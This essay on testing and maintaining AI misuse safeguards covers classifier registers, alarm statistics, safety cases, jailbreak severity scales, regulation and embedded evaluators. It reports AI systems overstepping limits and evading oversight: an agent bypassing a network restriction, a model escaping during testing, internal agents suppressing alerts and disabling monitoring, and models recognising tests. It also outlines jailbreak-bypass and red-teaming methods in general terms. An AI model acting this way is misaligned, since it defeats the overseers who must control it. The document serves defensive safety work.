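Consider a hypothetical developer whose chat model could help with biological weapons. It relies on refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring. Its register might look like this, with invented figures:

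| Safeguard | Performance requirement | Routine test | Owner | Compensating measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model alone refuses at least 90% of known attacks | Monthly, with the classifier off | Head of model training | Stricter classifier setting |
| Classifier | Misses no more than 1% of known attacks, and runs on every platform | Weekly, plus a daily check of each platform | Head of safeguards | Block all advanced biology for unverified users |
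| Account monitoring | Staff review 95% of serious flags within four hours and suspend accounts where necessary | Monthly drill with test accounts that imitate attackers | Head of misuse investigations | Cap the number of requests per account and stop opening new ones |

Each entry also records the date and result of the last test, the version tested, any exemptions, and the assumptions behind the requirement, for example that customers use the model only for chat. Anthropic, for instance, exempts some users from its classifiers' restrictions. Every such exemption would have an approver and an expiry date in the register, so that someone has to reconsider whether it is still justified.

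The owner is one person, with a deputy for absences. The owner can order a repair and apply the compensating measure without waiting for the people responsible for revenue. The drill for account monitoring has to test the whole process, including the staff who read the flags.

In the daily platform check, an automatic script uses every route by which people can reach the model to send a harmless request that the classifier should always block. The script then confirms that the classifier blocked and logged each request. A check like this could have revealed within a day that Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on its contractor platforms. Missing logs should also set off an alarm, because a classifier that is switched off records no failures.

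### Events that call for a retest

A weekly schedule is too slow for some changes and irrelevant to others. The developer would therefore also retest after any of these events:

- **A model update.** This includes small updates and further training. The classifier needs a new test too, even if nobody has altered it.
- **A new tool or platform.** If the model can now run programs, the old test set of chat requests no longer covers what customers do with it.
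- **A published jailbreak.** The developer tries the published version and several variations of it, on each safeguard.
- **A changed threshold.** New evidence that the model is more dangerous may mean that a 1% miss rate is too high. The developer then has to change the requirement before repeating the test.

Developers can also relax their safeguard requirements. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it reserved the right to turn them off if it found that a model did not reach the relevant capability threshold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase. Either decision may be reasonable, but the register should show the old requirement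 beside the new one, with the reason for the change.

### What developers already do

Developers already practise several parts of this scheme. Anthropic uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that its real-time classifiers may have missed. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for automated tests that can keep pace with frequent model updates, and for published reports on how well safeguards work. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk, which are triggers much like the retest triggers above. It adds that OpenAI considers at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

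OpenAI has also agreed some compensating measures in advance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule for training and testing capable models with tools. Monitors should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Requiring staff to show that the alert is false reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before the Challenger launch. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

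A pause also requires a working off switch. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is built into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own.

The rest is mainly a proposal. Companies may keep internal registers with numerical requirements and named owners, but their public documents mostly describe safeguards and procedures. Unless a company sets a numerical requirement beforehand, staff can explain away each slightly worse result, as NASA did with the O-rings.

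### How many misses should set off an alarm?

Suppose the classifier should miss no more than 1% of known attacks. Each week the developer tests it on 500 attacks drawn at random from a much larger collection and counts the misses. At a 1% miss rate, the count will average five but vary by chance. An alarm set at six misses would often go off even if the classifier hadn't degraded, but the developer would overlook serious decay if the alarm were set at 30.

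If each attack has the same small and independent chance of getting through, the number of misses approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number of misses m, the chance of exactly k misses is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Adding up the chances of zero to nine misses and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of an alarm at ten:

| True miss rate | Expected misses in 500 | Chance of ten or more |
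|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3% |
| 2% | 10 | 54% |
| 3% | 15 | 93% |
| 5% | 25 | More than 99.9% |

The alarm therefore goes off falsely in about 3% of tests, or once or twice a year with weekly testing. A single test detects a rise to 3% about 93% of the time, but a rise to 2% only just over half the time.

Lowering the alarm to eight misses would catch a rise to 3% about 98% of the time but would increase false alarms to 13%. Staff who investigate a false alarm every two months may stop taking alarms seriously. A larger test is better because, with 2,000 attacks and an alarm at 30 misses, false alarms fall to about 2% and the test catches a rise to 2% about 96% of the time. Automated attacks are cheap enough to make this practical.

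The calculation fails if the attacks are too similar. If 50 of the 500 are variations on one technique and the technique starts to work, the developer may see 50 misses at once. The developer should therefore also count misses by technique. The test can also become too easy if engineers train the classifier on the test attacks, because it may learn to recognise those attacks and little else. Somebody outside the engineering team therefore needs to keep part of the collection hidden from the engineers.

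Public benchmarks can help developers compare their results. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents a test of the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety performance in normal use and under jailbreak attacks. A developer that tracks this gap should also track the two results used to calculate it, because both can get worse while the gap stays the same. For example, if the share of safe answers falls from 99% to 95% in normal use and from 90% to 86% under attack, the gap remains nine percentage points.

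**New attacks.** The alarm covers only known attack methods, because the 500 attacks in the collection are a sample of those methods. Increasing the sample to 5,000 would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to new methods. Similarly, testing a gas detector more often does not reveal faults that the test cannot detect.

### Why each layer needs its own test

Attacking the complete system tests what a real attacker would face, but a working layer can hide a failing one, as it could in whole-system tests of the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

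Suppose that refusal training stops 90% of the attacks that the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 1% of attacks, 0.1% get past both safeguards, an average of one in every two tests of 500 attacks. If the classifier's miss rate rises to 3%, 0.3% get past both, or three in every two tests. An alarm set at three misses per test would have a false alarm rate about as low as before, or slightly lower, but it would catch this deterioration only 19% of the time, compared with 93% when testing the classifier alone.

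To test the classifier alone, the developer pairs it with a version of the model trained to answer every request. Otherwise the model refuses most requests, and those refusals give the classifier no harmful answers to detect. To test the model's refusals, the developer switches the classifier off. Both tests belong in a closed environment without real customers.

The complete system still needs its own test, because the figure of 0.1% assumes that the layers fail independently, and one well-chosen attack may defeat both. Testing each layer separately would also miss mistakes in how the layers connect, such as sending a working classifier only the first part of a long conversation.

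### From red teamers' effort to an estimate of risk

Red teaming can find new attacks, but the results are hard to turn into decisions. If an expert needs seven hours to get past a safeguard, is that enough? Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to answer this. Several of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute or at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their method has six steps:

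1. The developer sets a threshold, T, for the expected harm it will tolerate, for example in deaths a year.
2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
3. Red teamers try to get these requests answered despite the safeguards. The developer plots how many requests each person has fulfilled against the time spent, and scores every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).
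4. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate red team measures.
5. An "uplift model" converts the total effort into an estimate of how much harm the AI model adds.
6. The red team keeps working after release. The developer updates the estimate and acts before it exceeds T.

The fifth step compares two worlds, one with the safeguarded model and one without any model:

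extra risk = a × D × (P_post − P_none)

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. P_post is the average chance that an attempt succeeds with the safeguarded model, and P_none is the average chance without it. Both averages take into account that some people give up sooner than others.

To find P_post, the developer starts with the unprotected model and adds the time needed to get around the safeguards. If an attacker with an unprotected model makes Q useful requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time that the red team measured. The attacker then has the same chance of success, but reaches it later:

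p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The following figures are invented. Ten people a year each spend 100 days trying to cause a disaster. Without AI, each has a 1% chance of succeeding. With an unprotected model, they make two useful requests a day, and each person's chance is 2% after 20 days, 5% after 50 and 10% after 100. The unprotected model would therefore add an average of 10 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.9 successful attacks a year.

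Now suppose the safeguards add two days to each of an attacker's requests. In 100 days, the attacker gets 40 answers, which would have taken 20 days with an unprotected model. The attacker's chance of success is 2%, and the model adds 10 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.1 attacks a year. If the threshold is 0.2, the developer can release the model.

Some months later, the red team finds a method that reduces the effort to half a day per request. An attacker can now get 100 answers in 100 days, and the chance of success rises to 5%. The model adds 0.4 attacks a year, twice the threshold, so the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this kind of continuous signal as a way to respond quickly to new threats.

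A universal jailbreak is much worse than a narrow one because the attacker has to develop it only once. The six hours that AISI needed to develop one for GPT-5.5 would hardly matter to someone prepared to spend weeks on an attack. Novices would need longer, unless they could copy an expert's method. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the safeguards protect the public mainly by getting the attacker banned or the method blocked before the attacker obtains many answers.

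### Do the assumptions hold?

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical developer that trains its safeguards against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer allows itself one month to correct a dangerous situation.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a one-month limit is short enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. The estimated risk crossed the threshold only after three months, because attackers still needed time to use the model's answers. But that estimate depends on the example's parameters, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary.

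The month for correcting the problem starts when the developer identifies the growing risk, so a three-month margin leaves about two months to notice it. A developer that needed eleven months to notice a gap, as Anthropic did on its contractor platforms, could not rely on this safety case.

The two-week minimum may be reasonable for biological weapons, which require laboratory work to make, but it is harder to defend for hacking, where one answer might reveal a serious weakness in widely used software. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to justify when a few requests can cause great harm, and they leave fast attacks to future work.

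They also assume that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack, but publicity about it could attract more attackers. In the example above, an increase from 10 to 20 attempts a year would double the extra risk, even if the red team's results stayed the same.

Another claim in the safety case is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues could argue that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Some models can now tell a test from real use, so the argument needs newer evidence, although this ability does not mean that they would secretly help a terrorist.

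The weakest part may be the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's own commitments and the observation that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms came from inside the company. Checking the platforms daily would provide much better evidence than a commitment.

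They describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions, although they say developers can choose cautious values. But a model so cautious that it constantly predicts disaster will lead to unnecessary restrictions, and people may stop believing it. The method is probably more useful for tracking change than for estimating absolute risk. If evasion time falls by three quarters, the developer knows that risk has risen, even without knowing whether it started at 0.1 or 0.01 attacks a year.

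### Bug bounties and disclosure

Under a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders who find weaknesses. This brings in more people and more varied methods than an internal team has. Paying only for successful attacks also gives participants a reason to try hard, whereas employees who own shares in the company may not want to delay a release. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them.

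A bounty's results apply to the version of the safeguard that was tested. In Anthropic's 2025 paper on its classifiers, Sharma and colleagues report that red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 or more hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public challenge that February, a participant found one that worked on a later version. The earlier result was still evidence that the prototype was hard to defeat, but it could not rule out a successful attack by someone else.

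After Claude Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Following up on reports is just as important. The hypothetical developer would confirm receipt within a day, reproduce the attack, record the impairment in the register and tell the researcher when the repair has passed a retest.

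Disclosing a jailbreak publicly warns other developers and lets outsiders check the repair, but it also gives the method to attackers. Anthropic points out that security specialists have long thought responsible disclosure of ordinary software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The argument applies less clearly to jailbreaks, because a method that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model, or on an open-weight model that nobody can repair. A sensible compromise is to warn all affected developers privately first and publish the general weakness later, without a working prompt. Bounty contracts would have to allow researchers to do this.

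### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that a company and a government can disagree completely about the same jailbreak. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected more such cases and called in June for a predictable government process to assess how much risk a jailbreak poses (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic then published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026).

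The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four properties:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
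- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if no repair is likely soon, but not lower.

Anthropic illustrates the first property with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

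This comparison makes sense as a measure of added harm, but a safeguard can appear to improve only because other companies' models have become more dangerous. A developer should therefore record what it compared the jailbreak with. A jailbreak's discoverability score also changes, from zero while the method is secret to the full score once it is public, so somebody has to reassess the jailbreak when it leaks.

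A shared scale might not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, since Anthropic's account of the bypass implies little or no capability gain and the administration's implies a large one. But it would at least have made clear that they disagreed about capability gain, which testers can measure. The scale would help more if an independent body did the scoring.

0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents an alternative to Anthropic's proposal. Its scoring system rates a jailbreak's severity, flexibility and real-world impact, and is inspired by CVSS, the established scale for software vulnerabilities. None of these systems sets a deadline for the developer to act. The hypothetical developer would add deadlines to its register, for example one hour to restrict access for CJS-4 and one week to repair a CJS-2 weakness.

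### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case written at release can become outdated as quickly as the tests behind it. To prevent this, the developer can link each claim to an entry in the register. If the classifier misses ten of 500 attacks, or 2%, the claim that it misses no more than 1% loses its support, and so does every conclusion that relies on that claim. The owner then has to apply the compensating measure or show that the rest of the argument still holds.

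Such links are easier to maintain if the claims are small. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a safety case for a real deployment that covered nine ways in which a model's own behaviour might cause harm. The team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones, and wrote a couple of pages on each of the nine risks. If a test failed, readers could then see which small claim it undermined and what else it affected.

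OpenAI applied the idea earlier, to training, in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", published on 29 September 2026, nine days after one of its agents got past a network restriction. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and not later use by staff or customers. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

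Several of the guidelines would produce evidence that a safety case could use continuously:

- Developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and stop the work if the rate passes a set limit.
- Teams use versions of the model still in training to attack the closed environments that should contain it.
- A monitor alerts an on-call employee and automatically pauses a run before it can cause harm.
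- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

The guidelines also call for written dissent before a run and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wanted OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. This would give the developer far more data, just as a refinery learns more by investigating near misses than by waiting for explosions.

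By 18 November, OpenAI had begun putting guidelines into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company also has its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside the training environment. The pause after the September incident lasted 11 days, according to IT之家.

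## What makes a developer repair a weakened safeguard when repair is costly?

A developer is more likely to make a costly repair if leaving the safeguard weak would also have consequences for the developer, for example because a regulator, a court or its customers would notice. Developers accepted expensive delays in 2026, but often only after a failure had become public. Laws in the EU, California and New York deal mainly with safety plans and serious incidents, so when a safeguard has weakened without causing harm, they put less pressure on a company than Norwegian offshore rules do.

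### What a strict safeguard costs

A strict classifier blocks some harmless requests and needs extra computing power. Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that the version of Anthropic's classifiers they considered practical refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Wrongly blocking even a small percentage of harmless requests affects many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.38% of the others stops 99 dangerous requests and about 38,000 harmless ones. If a stricter setting caught 99.5% but doubled the wrongly blocked share, the developer would block another 38,000 harmless requests a day to stop one more dangerous request every two days. That could be worthwhile if answering the dangerous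 request would help someone make a biological weapon, but nearly all the complaints would come from people whose harmless requests were blocked.

Monitoring a model during training is also expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model processes. This monitoring adds about 20% to OpenAI's computing cost. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, since 7 August, for all use of Astra with software tools.

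The monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in July. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. He did not blame cost, but a developer that reserves expensive monitoring for its most capable models will leave a dangerous model unmonitored whenever it underestimates what that model can do.

Delays cost money too, because a postponed model earns nothing and customers may move to a rival. The developer feels these costs immediately but may never learn which disaster a safeguard prevented. In Rasmussen's model, work under such pressures drifts towards the safety boundary.

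Better engineering can make a safeguard less burdensome without weakening it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a redesigned system that refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing power. A developer with money for research may therefore not have to choose between a strict classifier and a convenient one.

### Changing the rule instead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company decides which protections a model needs. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

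Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. The new policy also introduced regular public risk reports, including the August report that disclosed the missing biological classifiers on the contractor platforms. The revision therefore removed a commitment but also gave outsiders information they could use against the company.

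OpenAI had made room for a similar adjustment ten months earlier. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
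- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time. Critics also objected to another change in the same update, which removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through rules for its models, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The critics said the change made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary, when it had been mandatory.

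A developer can reasonably argue for taking rivals into account. If a rival's equally capable model answers half of all dangerous requests, attackers can use that one, and a developer that raises its own blocking rate from 99% to 99.5% will protect few people. But the rival may repair its model later, or the government may withdraw it, and attackers would then need another weak model. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could also lower requirements across the industry, although OpenAI's last condition should stop its own safeguards from falling all the way to the rival's level.

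### When is a relaxation justified?

Relaxing a requirement is a justified correction if new evidence shows that it was stricter than necessary to control the hazard. An offshore operator could lower the required flow of a fire pump after closing part of the plant. Similarly, an AI developer could loosen a classifier if careful tests showed that the model gave no useful help with a certain kind of weapon, or if another tested safeguard now provided the same protection.

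A developer that reviews its requirements on a fixed date has less opportunity to fit them to a disappointing result than one that changes them after a failed test, a few days before a launch. In either case, someone with no stake in the launch should check the evidence.

Anthropic defended its revision differently, arguing that keeping the promise would achieve too little while competitors carried on. This argument did not depend on its models having become less dangerous or its safeguards more effective. Anthropic may be right, but the conclusion would also be convenient for a company under commercial pressure, and outsiders cannot tell from the argument how much that pressure influenced Anthropic's judgment.

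OpenAI's clause is easier to check because the company has promised to announce any adjustment, but it is unclear who would verify the claim that overall risk had not increased. Under the 2025 framework, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

### Costly restraint in 2026

Developers also held back models they could have sold. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. OpenAI had found in internal tests, before any customer used the model, that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

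Two circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it still had a new flagship model to sell. The decision also became public about a week after an agent bypassed a network restriction, when another failure would have been especially damaging.

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Because the example supported his argument and comes from Meta, it is less convincing than a decision backed by published tests.

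A rule written in advance also seems to have had some effect. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" level needs sufficient safeguards during development, as well as before release. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August after finding that it might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it had and said the model needed stronger safeguards. Without the threshold, the people who wanted to continue could more easily have argued that the model was only slightly more capable than the last one.

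OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, giving the plausible reason that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Readers will need to compare the new version with the old one, requirement by requirement, to see whether OpenAI has tightened or relaxed its rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI also paused some training and testing after their summer incidents. These pauses show that both companies would accept substantial disruption, but they are weaker evidence of what a company would do about a defect unknown to outsiders. Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments in April is better evidence, because it came before any of the summer's incidents had become known.

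### What the law requires after release

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and a provider that does not sign it must show compliance another way. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, postponed a separate set of duties, for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment.

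Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature amended to resemble the Californian law, take effect on 1 January 2027.

The table compares them with the Norwegian rules for offshore barriers:

| Rules | Retesting after changes | Reporting impaired safeguards | Outside audit | Power to stop operation |
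|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Review of changes, and verification throughout the facility's life | Staff must know which barriers are impaired, even if nobody has been hurt | The regulator carries out audits | The regulator can order a halt |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | New assessment before a significant change reaches the market | Serious incidents, and weaknesses that undermine the provider's safety report | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
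| California, SB 53 | New published assessment for a substantially modified model | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Not compulsory | Mainly fines, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Not compulsory | Mainly fines, up to $1 million and then $3 million |

The largest difference is in reporting. Norwegian operators have duties as soon as they know a barrier is impaired. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this greatly increases the danger. A biological classifier switched off for eleven months without known harm would probably not count.

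Leaving the classifier off could still break Californian law if the developer's published framework promised it, because the developer has a duty to follow that framework. This duty gives the promises some legal force, but also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep them vague. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, although the justification doesn't have to be a good one.

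OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies these duties. It serves as OpenAI's framework under the Californian law and as a public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. PSA similarly wants operators to write down the assumptions behind each barrier.

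But the document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around the systems that oversee it. Several of the worst failures of 2026 involved internal tests, so a framework that starts at release would apply to them late or not at all. SB 53 does require developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

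The EU is closest to Norway in its power to intervene, since the Commission can have a model taken off the market. No American state law in the table gives a regulator such a clear power. But the federal government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 offline in June, so an authority may be able to stop a model without a law written for that purpose. In that case, the developer cannot know in advance what standard it has to meet.

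### Lawsuits and investigations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the intrusion at Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests properly, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He calls the intrusion one of 80 known incidents.

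Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, this is a much greater threat than a $1 million fine. The lawsuit also concerns a model that was still being tested, and the laws on released models deal with such models less directly.

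No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI company had identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Bonta's complaint uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If candid reports mainly provide evidence for lawsuits, companies may publish less. Courts or regulators could reduce this risk by giving milder penalties to companies that promptly disclose and repair problems.

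The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). This could matter for safeguards because a company may be deceiving customers if it tells them a protection is in place after that protection has stopped working.

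### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI. The accord is only one page long, as noted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and has four layers:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to break into computer systems.
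2. An internal team that verifies these controls and fixes problems.
3. An external auditor who assesses independently whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

On paper, the second and third layers come close to barrier management because they concern whether controls work, not just whether they exist. But the accord is voluntary and, as Baker Botts points out, has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure.

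The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have the board committee meet.

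The auditor is therefore due a month before the standards. This order could help if the auditor influences the standards, but each company writes its own, so an auditor might certify that a company has met a low requirement. Norwegian operators also write many of their own performance requirements, but a regulator can challenge those requirements.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Developers used to bring in outsiders mostly to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures,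 such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs, and an evaluator who sees only the model cannot check these.

Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the 2026 failures support that conclusion. A tester using the public version of Claude would have found its biological classifiers working and could not have learned that they were off for contractors.

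On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to a French news report, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or confidential exchanges with lawyers, and they usually cannot see the design of the models.

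METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove passages only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. These terms address the weakness that Norway's auditors found at Goliat, where the regulator relied on what the operator chose to present.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is less independent. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and Anthropic itself wants evaluators to be financially independent of the developer. Buncefield's safety report, which a contractor wrote,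 showed that outside authorship alone offers little protection.

**OpenAI.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced its first four assessors. Their tasks, as set out in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and by the assessors themselves, differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
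- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. A second assessment will deal with the monitors.
- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

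Several researchers think this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, so it may not learn that a monitor is off if nobody thought to approve the engineer who knows.

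Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research as saying that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet the September pledge.

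OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The programme was not a response to Bonta's lawsuit. Both became public on the same day, but Transluce had dated its announcement three days earlier.

Outsiders with good access may still lack time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site in total and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read its criticism with care, but the investigators themselves acknowledged this limitation.

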